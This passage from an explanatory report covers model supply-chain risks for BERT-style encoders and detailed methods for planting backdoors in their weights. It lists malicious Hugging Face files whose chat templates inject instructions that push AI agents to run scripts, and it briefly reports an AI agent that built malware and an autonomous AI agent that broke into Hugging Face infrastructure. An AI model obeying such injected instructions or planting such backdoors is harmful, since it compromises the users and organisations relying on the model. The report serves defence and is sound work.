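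The tokenizer files hold the 30,000 vocabulary entries and a few settings. They contain no code, but they determine the encoder's input. If someone swapped the entries for "refused" and "approved", BERT would receive the number for "approved" whenever a customer wrote "refused", even with its weights unchanged. The library cannot check whether the vocabulary is the one BERT was trained with.

The weights are the largest download, at about 440 MB for 110 million numbers of four bytes each. The library checks that each table of numbers has the expected name and shape, but this check can't show whether the numbers are the ones Google trained.

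Finally, the library caches the files on the bank's disk. At each start, it checks the hub and downloads any newer version. Otherwise it uses the cached copy, so the bank also trusts anyone who can write to the cache directory.

### Pickle, safetensors and custom code

PyTorch, the library that Transformers runs on, traditionally saved weights with pickle, Python's format for storing almost any object. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, and those instructions can call functions, so opening the file can run any command its author chose. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has by default accepted only a restricted set of objects from these files, which blocks the usual attacks.

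The newer safetensors format contains no instructions for the loader to run. A file starts with a list of its tables, giving their names, shapes and positions, and the rest is numbers. The loader also rejects a file that the listed tables don't fill exactly (Düzgün, 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*), so an attacker can't append a program at the end. The hub offers bert-base-uncased in both formats, and current versions of Transformers load the safetensors version by default. The format is a good defence against code hidden in weights, but it doesn't detect whether the weights themselves have been tampered with, and it doesn't protect the other files in the repository.

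Custom code is also a problem for some encoders. BERT needs none, but NeoBERT and EuroBERT, two redesigned encoders from 2025, were released with their own Python files and instructions to turn on `trust_remote_code`. Turning it on runs the publisher's code with access to everything the developer's account can reach. If the publisher later changes those files, the next load may run the new version.

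### Look-alike and abandoned names

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and redacts personal data in text, a task developers often use encoders for. On 7 May, the security company HiddenLayer found a copy under the account name "Open-OSS" instead of "openai". HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the model card copied OpenAI's nearly word for word but added instructions to download the repository and run a script. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

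The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns typical of automatic registration. The number of real victims is unknown and probably far below the number of downloads. HiddenLayer also found six repositories with nearly the same script under another account, all with the names of text generators (listed in The Hacker News, 2026).

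A fake BERT could use the same trick, because the damage came from running the script and didn't depend on the model's architecture or the format of its weights. Anyone who followed the instructions on the page was at risk, though a developer who only passed the repository's name to the Transformers library should have been safe from this script.

An attacker may also be able to take over a name that once belonged to a genuine publisher. If the publisher deletes its account and someone else registers the name, programs that still use the old address will download the new owner's files. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks demonstrated this in September 2025 and found that Google's and Microsoft's model catalogues still contained models whose original accounts no longer existed.

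This matters most for checkpoints that belong to individuals. For example, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is derived from a six-layer MiniLM stored under the personal account "nreimers". If that account closed and its name became available, programs that load the six-layer model by name would be at risk, but programs that load all-MiniLM-L6-v2 would not, because it is stored under the Sentence Transformers account.

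### Loading flaws disclosed in June and July 2026

Turning off `trust_remote_code` protects users only if the library enforces the setting. On 4 June 2026, the company Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in Transformers that let a malicious configuration file run code even with the option off, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (2026). The file could name a second repository, and the library would download and run Python code from it.

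Accounts differ on which versions of Hugging Face Transformers were exposed. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Tarre's *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* (2026) gives a narrower range, from 4.56.0 to 5.2.x. VPNCentral's *Hugging Face Transformers RCE Flaw Can Run Code Through Malicious Model Configs* traces the flaw to a feature that downloads optimised code for attention and similar operations, which would fit the narrower range if older versions lacked that feature. On either account, updating to 5.3.0 or later fixes the flaw.

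Encoders were probably exposed to this flaw. INCIBE's record mentions the command for loading text generators, but the setting involved concerns attention, which BERT-style models also use. The genuine bert-base-uncased was harmless as long as nobody had altered its configuration. The risk was to developers who tried an unfamiliar variant and thought the option protected them.

A narrower flaw affected LightGlue, a type of model that matches points between two images. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-5241*, Transformers read the permission to run custom code from the LightGlue model's own configuration, so a publisher could allow the code to run even if the user had refused. The flaw could also affect someone trying to load BERT, because the library's general loading command chooses the model type from the configuration, and a repository with "bert" in its name can contain a configuration that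 specifies LightGlue. A developer who uses the library's BERT class instead should avoid this problem.

The July disclosures concerned Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reports three flaws that Zafran Security published on 27 July. One arose because Diffusers fetched a model in two requests and checked for custom code only after the first. An attacker who changed the configuration between the requests could get unchecked code to run. Zafran measured the gap at about 0.3 seconds, but warned that someone who briefly altered a popular repository would catch some downloads in that gap by chance.

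Hugging Face had fixed all three flaws in Diffusers 0.38.0 on 1 May, almost three months before Zafran published. According to The Hacker News, they affected people who load custom pipelines, the Python programs that tie an image generator's parts together. Loading BERT doesn't involve Diffusers, so these flaws didn't affect encoders. Zafran also reported a parallel flaw in Transformers and said Hugging Face's security team had acknowledged it. Infosecurity Magazine doesn't give the affected versions or model types, so this flaw could still affect encoders.

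### The November 2026 cases

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, which together had 2,428 downloads by the next day. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports 2,807 downloads shortly afterwards. All five used GGUF, a format for running text generators on a personal computer.

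Two of the five models carried a Windows program that gives an attacker remote control of the computer. It was stored after the last table of weights, in a part of the file that the loading software does not read. The attacker also altered the chat template, a small program inside the file that arranges each conversation into the text the model receives. The altered template added a hidden instruction that made the model begin every answer with a command. A user who copied and ran that command would unpack and start the hidden program. The other three models had no hidden program, but their templates were written to make AI agents download and run a script.

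An ordinary BERT checkpoint was not exposed to either attack. The safetensors format leaves no room for the hidden program, and an encoder does not generate text that could contain a command. Someone can convert an encoder to GGUF and append a program to the file, but the program would not run until something else started it.

The reported finds all involve chat templates and hidden bytes in GGUF files, so the scan's rate of five in 3.27 million is better evidence that this kind of attack was rare than that malicious repositories are. A single-day scan also misses anything Hugging Face had already removed. In May, The Next Web (2026) reported hundreds of malicious models on the hub that could run code on users' machines.

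The scan would have missed one case that is closer to encoders. On 24 November, an account published a fake Llama model containing a program that steals credentials. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises an investigation by the security company JFrog. The repository's configuration pointed to malicious Python files, and two pickle files contained the same program. An AI agent had built the model, and 14 seconds after the upload it ran the program on its own machine and published its own passwords. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of another victim.

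Both methods could also be used in a repository that claimed to contain BERT. They would fail under current default settings, because `trust_remote_code` is off and PyTorch restricts what it accepts from pickle files. Users who turn that option on or run old software remain at risk.

At the end of the month, JFrog found 3,501 fake demonstration pages and at least 201 model repositories on Hugging Face that advertised cheats for the game Roblox. According to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*, the pages and repositories led visitors through several websites to a program that stole passwords. Nobody had to load a model, so the case is relevant to BERT only because it shows how easily someone can fill the hub with fake pages.

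In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of the infrastructure of the hub itself. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or demonstrations, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

### Pinning a version

Every version of a repository on the hub has a commit hash, a long identifier calculated from its contents and history. If the bank gives this hash when it loads BERT, it gets that version or an error. This prevents the bank from unknowingly loading the publisher's later changes, or files from someone who has stolen the account or registered its abandoned name. A version label such as "main" doesn't give this protection, because the publisher can move it to different files.

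Pinning a version would have helped against one of the GGUF attacks. The attacker uploaded the models with the Windows program already inside and rewrote the chat templates later. Users who had pinned the first version would still have had the program on their disks, but not the template with the instructions to start it.

Someone has to examine the files before pinning a version, because pinning a malicious version only preserves it. A hash also covers only one repository. In the June flaw, the configuration could fetch code from a second repository, whose contents could still have changed if only the first was pinned. Unlike the model files, the loading software needs to be updated, because a bank that never updates Transformers keeps all of the library's old flaws.

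### Signing

A publisher can sign a checkpoint with a private key $k$ that nobody else has. If $f$ is the set of files and $H$ a hash function, the signature is

$$s = \mathrm{Sign}_k\big(H(f)\big)$$

and anyone with the matching public key $K$ can check it:

$$\mathrm{Verify}_K\big(H(f),\, s\big) = \text{true}$$

If the check succeeds, someone with the private key signed exactly these files. Changing a single weight after signing changes $H(f)$ and makes the check fail. But neither calculation tests how the model behaves, so the signature is still valid if the publisher planted a backdoor before signing or unknowingly started from a tampered checkpoint.

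The bank also has to decide whose key to accept. The people behind "Open-OSS" could have signed their fake Privacy Filter, and the signature would have proved that it came from Open-OSS. The bank would have been safe only if it had required a signature made with OpenAI's key.

Conversion also makes old encoders harder to verify with signatures. Google released BERT for TensorFlow, and the PyTorch and safetensors files on the hub are conversions with different hashes, so a Google signature on the original files would not match them. Whoever converts a checkpoint has to sign the new files, and the bank then has to trust that person as well.

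### Scanning and inventories

Hugging Face runs several malware scanners on uploaded files. To catch a malicious file, a scanner has to read it the same way the loading software does, and attackers look for files that the two read differently. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198) describes a model uploaded on 27 March 2026 that gave an attacker remote access to any machine that loaded it. The malicious code was in plain text, but inside an old type of archive that PyTorch could open but the scanners couldn't. Every scanner on the hub missed it, and the model stayed online until the researcher reported it three days later.

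The agent in JFrog's November case found a simpler way past the scanners. Its second model contained only Python files and no weights, so a scanner for pickle files had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Scanning is still worth doing because it takes little effort and catches known tricks, but a clean result is weak evidence that a repository is safe. These scanners also look only for programs and don't check whether a model's 110 million weights have been altered to change its behaviour.

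When a scan or a researcher finds a problem with a model file, the bank needs to know whether it has that file. An inventory records each model's source, commit hash, file hashes and parent checkpoint, and the version of the software that loads it. The record of parent checkpoints will often have gaps, as it does for all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Removing a repository from the hub doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, confirmed that Hugging Face had disabled all five malicious GGUF repositories by 29 November, but found one of the models still available from Ollama, another service for downloading models, with 173 downloads. Cornelißen identified it without downloading it, by matching its hash to that of the malicious file. A bank with file hashes in its inventory could run the same check on its own models in minutes.

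### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document them, publish a summary of the training content and have a policy on copyright. These duties almost certainly don't apply to small encoders. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines give an indicative test for whether a model is general-purpose, which it meets if it took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text.

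BERT-style encoders fail the second part, because they return vectors, labels and scores. They also fall short on computation. A common estimate for training a transformer is six operations per parameter per token:

$$C \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

| Encoder (largest version) | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of $10^{23}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
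| RoBERTa | 355 million | 2 trillion | $4.3 \times 10^{21}$ | 4% |
| ModernBERT | 395 million | 2 trillion | $4.7 \times 10^{21}$ | 5% |
| mmBERT | 307 million | 3 trillion | $5.5 \times 10^{21}$ | 6% |
| Ettin | 1 billion | 2 trillion | $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ | 12% |
| EuroBERT | 2.1 billion | 5 trillion | $6.3 \times 10^{22}$ | 63% |

The law is a little less clear for the largest encoders. A recital in the Act suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, should count as general. EuroBERT and the largest Ettin fit that description. The Commission's guidelines suggest otherwise, but they aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

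Some embedding models are made from large text generators, which may well be general-purpose models. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies such a generator normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, and turning a generator into an embedding model usually takes far less.

Even if the Act's rules for general-purpose models covered an encoder, they would do little about the attacks described here. They require cybersecurity protection only for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than $10^{25}$ operations, over a hundred times EuroBERT's total. Separate rules apply to AI systems with high-risk uses, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness, whatever model they contain. Those rules could apply if the bank used its encoder to help decide who gets a loan, but they probably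 wouldn't apply to a filter that only sorts complaints.

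## Backdoors planted in an encoder's weights

A checkpoint can come in a safe file format, with a valid signature and a clean malware scan, and still contain a backdoor. Suppose an attacker takes Google's BERT, trains it further so that a chosen trigger distorts its output, and publishes the result as a BERT for financial text. A bank downloads it, adds a new head and fine-tunes the whole model on its own labelled messages to build a message filter. None of those messages contains the trigger. The filter passes the bank's accuracy tests. Months later the attacker sends a complaint containing the trigger, and the filter puts it in the wrong category.

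The attacker loses control of the checkpoint once the bank downloads it, and may not know what the bank will use it for. But the attacker may be able to query the finished system. In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021) imagine a spam filter that its owner runs as an online service, so the attacker can try triggers until one works.

### Forgetting during fine-tuning

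The attacker's main obstacle is that the bank's training changes the weights that the backdoor depends on. Let $\mathcal{L}_B$ be the backdoor's loss, which is low when triggered texts (texts that contain the trigger) get the output the attacker wants. Let $g_B$ be its gradient, the list of numbers that gives how fast the loss rises with each weight, and $g_F$ the gradient of the bank's own loss. One step of ordinary fine-tuning with learning rate $\eta$ changes the backdoor's loss to approximately

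$$\mathcal{L}_B(\theta - \eta\, g_F) \approx \mathcal{L}_B(\theta) - \eta\; g_B \cdot g_F$$

If $g_B \cdot g_F$ is negative, the two goals conflict and the step weakens the backdoor. If the product is close to zero, the step hardly affects the backdoor.

The bank's messages contain no triggers, so fine-tuning on them never corrects the backdoor directly. The backdoor fades as a side effect when fine-tuning adjusts shared weights for other reasons. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, which helps the attacker, but the attacker has to choose the weights before knowing what $g_F$ will be.

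The bank also discards any head the attacker used and trains its own from random starting values. A backdoor in the checkpoint therefore has to act through the vector that the encoder passes to the new head, which the attacker has never seen, because the checkpoint can't store the answer "not a complaint".

### RIPPLe and layerwise poisoning

An attacker who can guess the task has an easier job. RIPPLe, which Keita Kurita, Paul Michel and Graham Neubig published in 2020, assumes that the attacker knows the victim will classify, say, the sentiment of reviews, and has a similar public dataset to practise on. The attacker trains the encoder to give triggered reviews the target label. As Cheng and colleagues describe it, RIPPLe adds a penalty for conflict between the two gradients:

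$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_B(\theta) + \lambda \max\big(0,\; -\,g_B \cdot g_F\big)$$

The attacker estimates $g_F$ from the public dataset, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is positive when the expected fine-tuning would weaken the backdoor and zero otherwise. Training therefore favors weights at which the backdoor works and the victim's first fine-tuning steps are unlikely to undo it.

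The full attack, RIPPLES, also replaces the trigger's row in the table of starting vectors with one made to suit the task. For example, a review containing the trigger then produces an output vector like that of a positive review. When the victim trains a new head to recognise positive reviews, the head also learns to classify triggered reviews as positive. Cheng and colleagues describe a later attack by Wenkai Yang's team that replaces only this row, so the model's behaviour on clean text barely changes.

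Linyang Li and colleagues (2021) tried a different way to keep fine-tuning from erasing a backdoor. Fine-tuning mainly changes an encoder's top layers, and ordinary poisoning tends to affect the same layers because its loss is calculated from the final output. Their layerwise attack calculates a backdoor loss from the output of every layer, which teaches the lower layers to react to the trigger too. They also used triggers that work only when several words appear together. A defender might be able to test all 30,000 entries in BERT's vocabulary one at a time, but would have to test up to about 450 million pairs to find a two-word trigger.

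Both attacks depend on the attacker guessing the task roughly right. Shen and colleagues tested how much this matters by training RIPPLES on short film reviews and then fine-tuning the poisoned encoder for other tasks. They did the same with their own attack, which uses no task labels. Their measure is the smallest number of times they had to insert the trigger into a text to change its label, averaged over the test texts:

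| Dataset | Task | Average length in words | Insertions, RIPPLES | Insertions, Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentiment | 23 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Amazon | Sentiment | 99 | 2.35 | 1.30 |
| IMDB | Sentiment | 299 | 4.03 | 1.53 |
| Twitter | Abusive language | 37 | 6.27 | 1.14 |
| Enron | Spam | 327 | 9.30 | 5.02 |
| Ling-Spam | Spam | 884 | 8.85 | 6.17 |

RIPPLES worked perfectly on the dataset it was made for and less well on longer reviews. On tweets, which are nearly as short as the original reviews, it needed more than six insertions because the task was different. These results come from a competing team, so they may understate how well RIPPLES works. They also show that the spam filter in Shen and colleagues' own example is one of the harder targets for their attack, and five or six copies of a nonsense word in an email might well attract attention.

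### A fixed vector for every triggered text

Shen and colleagues avoid the need for a label by choosing an output vector instead. They start with two copies of BERT, freeze one as a reference and train the other. Let $h_i(x;\theta)$ be the output vector for token $i$ of text $x$, and $\theta_0$ the original weights. On clean text, the loss keeps every vector close to the reference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{clean}} = \sum_i \mathrm{MSE}\big(h_i(x;\theta),\, h_i(x;\theta_0)\big)$$

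MSE is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between two vectors. On a text $x'$ that contains the trigger, the loss pulls the [CLS] vector towards a fixed vector $v$ and keeps the other tokens' vectors normal:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{trigger}} = \mathrm{MSE}\big(h_{\mathrm{[CLS]}}(x';\theta),\, v\big) + \sum_{i \neq \mathrm{[CLS]}} \mathrm{MSE}\big(h_i(x';\theta),\, h_i(x';\theta_0)\big)$$

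Without the first loss, the encoder could meet the attacker's objective by returning $v$ for every input, and the bank would notice at once that its filter was useless.

A toy example shows why this works with any head. The encoder's [CLS] vector has two numbers, $h = (h_1, h_2)$, and a head calculates one score from them, with a positive score meaning "complaint". Bank A's training produces the score $3h_1 - 2h_2 - 0.5$. Bank B starts from the same checkpoint and ends up with $2h_1 - 3h_2$. The attacker has planted one trigger that makes the encoder output $(-1,-1)$ and another that makes it output $(1,1)$.

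| Message | Vector | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The bank refused the loan." | (0.9, 0.1) | 2.0, complaint | 1.5, complaint |
| "Thank you for your help." | (0.2, 0.8) | −1.5, other | −2.0, other |
| Either message with the first trigger | (−1, −1) | −1.5, other | 1.0, complaint |
| Either message with the second trigger | (1, 1) | 0.5, complaint | −1.0, other |

With the first trigger, both messages reach the head as the same two numbers, so the head has to give both the same answer. This is true of any head that uses only the [CLS] vector, however complicated.

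The attacker still can't know in advance which answer a trigger will produce. Both banks classify the ordinary messages correctly, but they classify the first trigger differently. Their training messages have vectors around (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8), with none near (−1, −1), so which side of the boundary that point falls on depends on the details of each bank's training.

Planting two triggers with opposite vectors helps. If the head's score is $w \cdot h + b$, the two triggers get

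$$s(v) = w \cdot v + b, \qquad s(-v) = -\,w \cdot v + b$$

These have opposite signs whenever $|w \cdot v|$ is larger than $|b|$. An attacker who plants both triggers can then get either label, and needs only a few queries to find out which trigger produces which label.

With more labels, the attacker needs more triggers. Shen and colleagues compared two ways of spreading the triggers' vectors. Nine triggers whose vectors moved gradually from all −1 to all +1 reached an average of 75% of the labels in a four-topic news dataset over ten repetitions. Eight triggers with vectors at the corners of a cube reached 95%. On a nine-label dataset of YouTube texts, eight triggers reached 67.8% of the labels and sixteen reached 82%. A targeted attack on a particular label therefore becomes likely as the number of triggers grows, but not guaranteed.

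In practice the bank also fine-tunes the encoder, so a triggered message no longer produces exactly $v$. Suppose it produces $v + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ differs from message to message. The score is then $s(v) + w \cdot \varepsilon$, and the backdoor still works unless the second term changes the score's sign. For Bank A's first trigger, $w \cdot \varepsilon$ would have to exceed 1.5. This simple model can explain why forgetting is gradual, with the trigger failing first on a few texts and then on more.

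### Results for BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and DeBERTa

Shen and colleagues planted their backdoors using 280,000 text samples, which is much less work than pretraining. They then fine-tuned the models, usually on 8,000 labelled examples. The models were about as accurate on clean text as an unaltered BERT. When the triggers were nine unusual English words, changing the label of an Amazon review took an average of 2.40 insertions, and changing the label of a tweet took 1.88.

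The Amazon experiment was repeated with the triggers "cf" and "uw" in other model families, including XLNet and BART. XLNet is a 2019 encoder that learns to predict tokens in varying orders, and BART combines an encoder with a text generator.

| Model | Accuracy on clean reviews | Insertions, "cf" | Insertions, "uw" |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 94.70% | 1.00 | 1.17 |
| BART | 95.85% | 1.03 | 1.99 |
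| ALBERT | 93.50% | 1.75 | 1.08 |
| RoBERTa | 94.80% | 1.62 | 3.13 |
| DeBERTa | 95.75% | 2.65 | 2.19 |

In separate tests on BERT, the same triggers needed 1.00 and 1.07 insertions. The attack worked on every family tested, despite their differences in design. RoBERTa and DeBERTa look slightly more resistant, but two triggers on one dataset are too few to rank the families, particularly as RoBERTa did better than DeBERTa against one trigger and worse against the other. Shen and colleagues didn't test ELECTRA, and ModernBERT came out three years later. Both produce an output vector for every token, which is all the two losses require, so the method could be tried on them, but these results don't show how well a backdoor would survive their fine-tuning.

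A developer who avoids the [CLS] vector isn't necessarily safe either. Many systems average all the token vectors instead, and a BERT with a backdoor aimed at the average needed only 1.00 or 1.29 insertions, depending on the trigger. When the backdoor was aimed at every token, a model fine-tuned to recognise names labelled 98.47% of the name tokens correctly in normal text and none of them when the text contained "cf".

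Shen and colleagues also swapped parts between the clean and altered models to locate the backdoor. The altered layers still produced the malicious vector with clean BERT's table of starting vectors, while clean layers with the altered table behaved normally. So this backdoor is in the layers, whereas the RIPPLES attack also depends on the trigger's row in the table. In the altered model's upper layers, an unusually large share of the attention from [CLS] went to the trigger.

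### NeuBA, BadPre and TransTroj

NeuBA (2021), by Zhengyan Zhang and colleagues, also links triggers to fixed vectors, but through an extra task during pretraining and without the frozen reference model. Shen and colleagues tested the backdoored model that Zhang's group had uploaded to Hugging Face. With one trigger at the start of the text, the attack success rate averaged 31.0% across six triggers, ranging from 6.5% to 98.7%. Shen and colleagues' own method averaged 78.3% with the same triggers. Their two attempts to reproduce NeuBA did little better than the uploaded model, which makes it less likely that the low average comes from one bad file, though the comparison was still made by the developers of a rival method.

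*BadPre* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2021) plants a backdoor without choosing a target vector. The attack continues BERT's masked language modelling, but in texts with a trigger it replaces the words that the model should predict with random ones. The model can't predict a random word from its context, so it does best by ignoring the context and guessing according to how common each word is. This is probably why the encoder learns to discard the content of triggered texts.

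They fine-tuned the result for ten tasks, six of which appear below. The scores are accuracies, except for SQuAD and named-entity recognition, which use F1, a measure that accounts for both missed and false answers.

| Task | Clean BERT, normal text | BadPre, normal text | BadPre, text with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 91.74 | 92.43 | 51.26 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 84.13 | 83.40 | 33.02 |
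| The same, with little training data (RTE) | 65.70 | 60.65 | 47.29 |
| Whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) | 91.21 | 90.46 | 50.54 |
| Finding an answer (SQuAD 2.0) | 75.37 | 72.40 | 60.94 |
| Finding names | 91.33 | 90.62 | 40.94 |

On triggered text, accuracy falls to about a half in tasks with two labels and a third in MNLI, which has three. A model that gave every text the same label would score about that on an evenly divided test. The evidence is clearer in another of the ten tasks, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing. There the backdoored model scored 31.62% and never correctly identified a matching pair, as if it were answering "different" every time. BadPre therefore seems to have much the same effect as a fixed vector, though the attacker has less control over the answer. The trigger words alone don't explain the damage, because the clean model scored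 almost normally on most of the triggered texts.

In one case, the backdoor noticeably reduced performance on normal text, lowering the RTE score by five points. Chen and colleagues also tried replacing the predicted words with antonyms, but this did not produce a working backdoor. They suggest that this is because antonyms fit the same contexts. Predicting "approved" instead of "refused" still depends on the content of the sentence, so the training does not push the model to discard that content.

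In *Model Supply Chain Poisoning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) address the problem of the unknown label with an attack called TransTroj. A hand-picked vector may lie nowhere near the class the attacker wants, so TransTroj instead targets the average vector of about ten real examples of that class. Before altering the weights, it also adjusts the trigger so that even the clean model places triggered inputs near those examples. The victim's own training data should then help preserve the backdoor, because fine-tuning keeps the real examples of the class together.

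TransTroj's reported experiments are all on image models, so the results can't be compared with those of NeuBA and BadPre on text. After 20 passes of fine-tuning on six tasks, TransTroj had success rates of 91% to 100% on the three models used for comparison. NeuBA, adapted to images, ranged from 3% to 82%. On one task, NeuBA's success rate fell from 97% after the second pass to 46% after the twelfth, which illustrates how a model can forget a backdoor during fine-tuning.

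TransTroj is also less general than the label "task-agnostic" suggests. A trigger for "sunflower" worked on three datasets, but all three had a sunflower class. The trigger is a faint change to every pixel, which has no direct equivalent in text because tokens are discrete. According to Cheng and colleagues, Wei Du's team has applied a related idea to language models, replacing the hand-picked vectors with an automated search for triggers and vectors that cover more labels.

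### Side effects in unrelated tasks

The toy example suggests that even a backdoor for one task could disrupt others, because it moves triggered texts to an unusual part of the encoder's output space. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *The Ripple Effect*, measured this on BERT, BART and two text generators, GPT-2 and T5. In one experiment, they trained BERT to label any film review containing the word "Trump" as negative. The backdoor worked on 99.96% of triggered reviews, while accuracy on normal reviews fell only from 92.71% to 91.57%.

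The encoder was then used to sort encyclopaedia entries into 14 categories, a task unrelated to sentiment. When "Trump" replaced the first word of each entry, the classifier assigned 99.88% of entries to "Animal", compared with 6.09% without the trigger.

To compare cases, Zhang and colleagues measure how far the distribution of labels shifts:

$$D = \sum_{y} P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

Here $P(y)$ is the share of triggered texts that get label $y$, and $Q(y)$ is the share of normal texts that do. $D$ is zero if the trigger leaves the shares unchanged. If every triggered text gets the same label $y$, $D$ is $\log(1/Q(y))$, which is about 2.8 for "Animal". The measured value was 2.79.

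The label produced by the side effect was sometimes predictable. When the original backdoor labelled news articles as business, encyclopaedia entries containing the trigger were classified as companies, and when it labelled them as sports, the entries were classified as athletes. But with a science and technology backdoor, the entries were again classified as animals, so similarity in meaning between the labels can't be the whole explanation.

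These side effects make the backdoor easier to notice. "Trump" is a common word, and somebody would soon notice if a classifier labelled encyclopaedia articles about him as articles about animals. But Zhang and colleagues showed that an attacker can largely prevent these side effects. They trained the encoder on four additional tasks in which triggered texts kept their correct labels, then tested it on ten tasks it hadn't seen. For a classifier of shop products, $D$ fell from 0.964 to 0.001. The original backdoor still worked on over 99% of triggered film reviews, and on 83% to 91% of triggered texts when BERT was adapted to a different sentiment dataset. A developer who tests a suspicious word on an unrelated task may therefore find nothing wrong.

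In Zhang and colleagues' procedure, the user freezes the encoder and trains only the head. A backdoor survives most easily in this case because the encoder's weights don't change. Full fine-tuning generally weakens backdoors and would probably weaken some of these side effects too, but the paper's main results don't show by how much.

### How realistic the attacks are

A nonsense trigger word such as "cf" almost never appears by accident, and an attacker who writes the message can easily add it, but it looks odd, especially when a long text needs five copies. A name or an ordinary word looks natural and could activate the backdoor in messages other people write, but normal use may also expose it. Other researchers have used sentence structure as the trigger, so that no individual word stands out. Cheng and colleagues describe their own version, which works without knowledge of the victim's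 task.

It seems natural to expect fine-tuning to erase triggers that are common in the bank's messages and to spare rare ones. Shen and colleagues found something different. In their 8,000 Amazon reviews, "the" appeared 40,124 times and needed an average of 1.72 insertions after fine-tuning. "Useful" appeared 128 times and needed 3.46. Fine-tuning did the most damage to triggers that the task itself depends on, with "bad" needing 14.8 insertions and "great" 8.40. An attacker may therefore do better with a word that is irrelevant to the victim's task than with a rare one. ("The" doesn't set off the backdoor in every review, because the encoder responds only when the word appears often enough.)

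Most of Shen and colleagues' triggers worked well until the fine-tuning set reached 128,000 reviews. At that size some weakened badly, and at 512,000 reviews the attack no longer worked. They note that most classification datasets on Hugging Face have fewer than 100,000 examples. The bank's 10,000 labelled messages would be well within the range where the backdoor survives.

Repeating the same data is much less effective than adding new data. Over 25 passes, most triggers weakened a little at first and then levelled off. If those passes used the standard 8,000 reviews, the model was trained on 200,000 reviews in total, but most were repeats that it had already learned to classify. Shen and colleagues think new examples keep changing the weights after repeated ones have stopped. So the bank probably can't remove a backdoor by training for longer on the messages it has.

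The learning rate should matter too, since a higher one lets the weights move further, but Shen and colleagues didn't vary it. The image experiments by Wang and colleagues only hint at an effect. NeuBA kept a success rate of 56% to 82% on a model fine-tuned at a learning rate of 0.00001, and only 3% to 14% on another at 0.0001. But it kept 49% to 64% on a third model, also at 0.0001, so the choice of model matters too. To separate the two effects, someone would have to fine-tune the same backdoored encoder at several learning rates.

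All these experiments also assume that the victim has already chosen the backdoored checkpoint. Most people who want BERT download it from Google's account, where an attacker can't simply replace it. Shen and colleagues suggest that an attacker could attract users with a model for a specialised field or a new architecture. This is plausible because developers often build on specialised encoders from small teams and individuals, but none of these experiments measures how many people would download a malicious one.

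Researchers planted the backdoors in all the encoders in these studies. Two of the teams uploaded theirs to Hugging Face, and Shen and colleagues labelled their upload as backdoored. Hugging Face confirmed to them that the threat was serious. The uploads show that a backdoored encoder can reach the hub, but not that criminals have tried to put one there. The malicious repositories that security companies reported on Hugging Face in 2026 relied on getting victims to run a program, which can steal passwords immediately and doesn't have to survive fine-tuning.

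These papers report no real case of a planted backdoor, but that is only weak evidence that nobody has planted one. The hub's malware scanners and a victim's accuracy tests would probably miss it. Someone who knew the trigger could demonstrate the backdoor in seconds, but anyone else would have to suspect the checkpoint first and then search for the trigger.

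## Finding and removing a planted backdoor

A bank's options for dealing with a suspected backdoor depend on what it has access to. If it rents its message filter as an online service, it sees only the input messages and output labels. If it downloaded a ready-made classifier, it can examine every weight of the downstream model. If it fine-tuned the model itself, it also has the checkpoint from before fine-tuning. Several of the defences also require a related checkpoint that the bank trusts to be clean, which it may or may not have in each case.

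### With only the incoming messages

A nonsense trigger such as "cf" makes a sentence less natural. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, use this to delete triggers before the classifier reads them. They run each message through the text generator GPT-2 and calculate its perplexity, which is high when the words are hard to predict. If $p_0$ is the perplexity of the whole message and $p_i$ its perplexity without word $i$, the suspicion score of that word is

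$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

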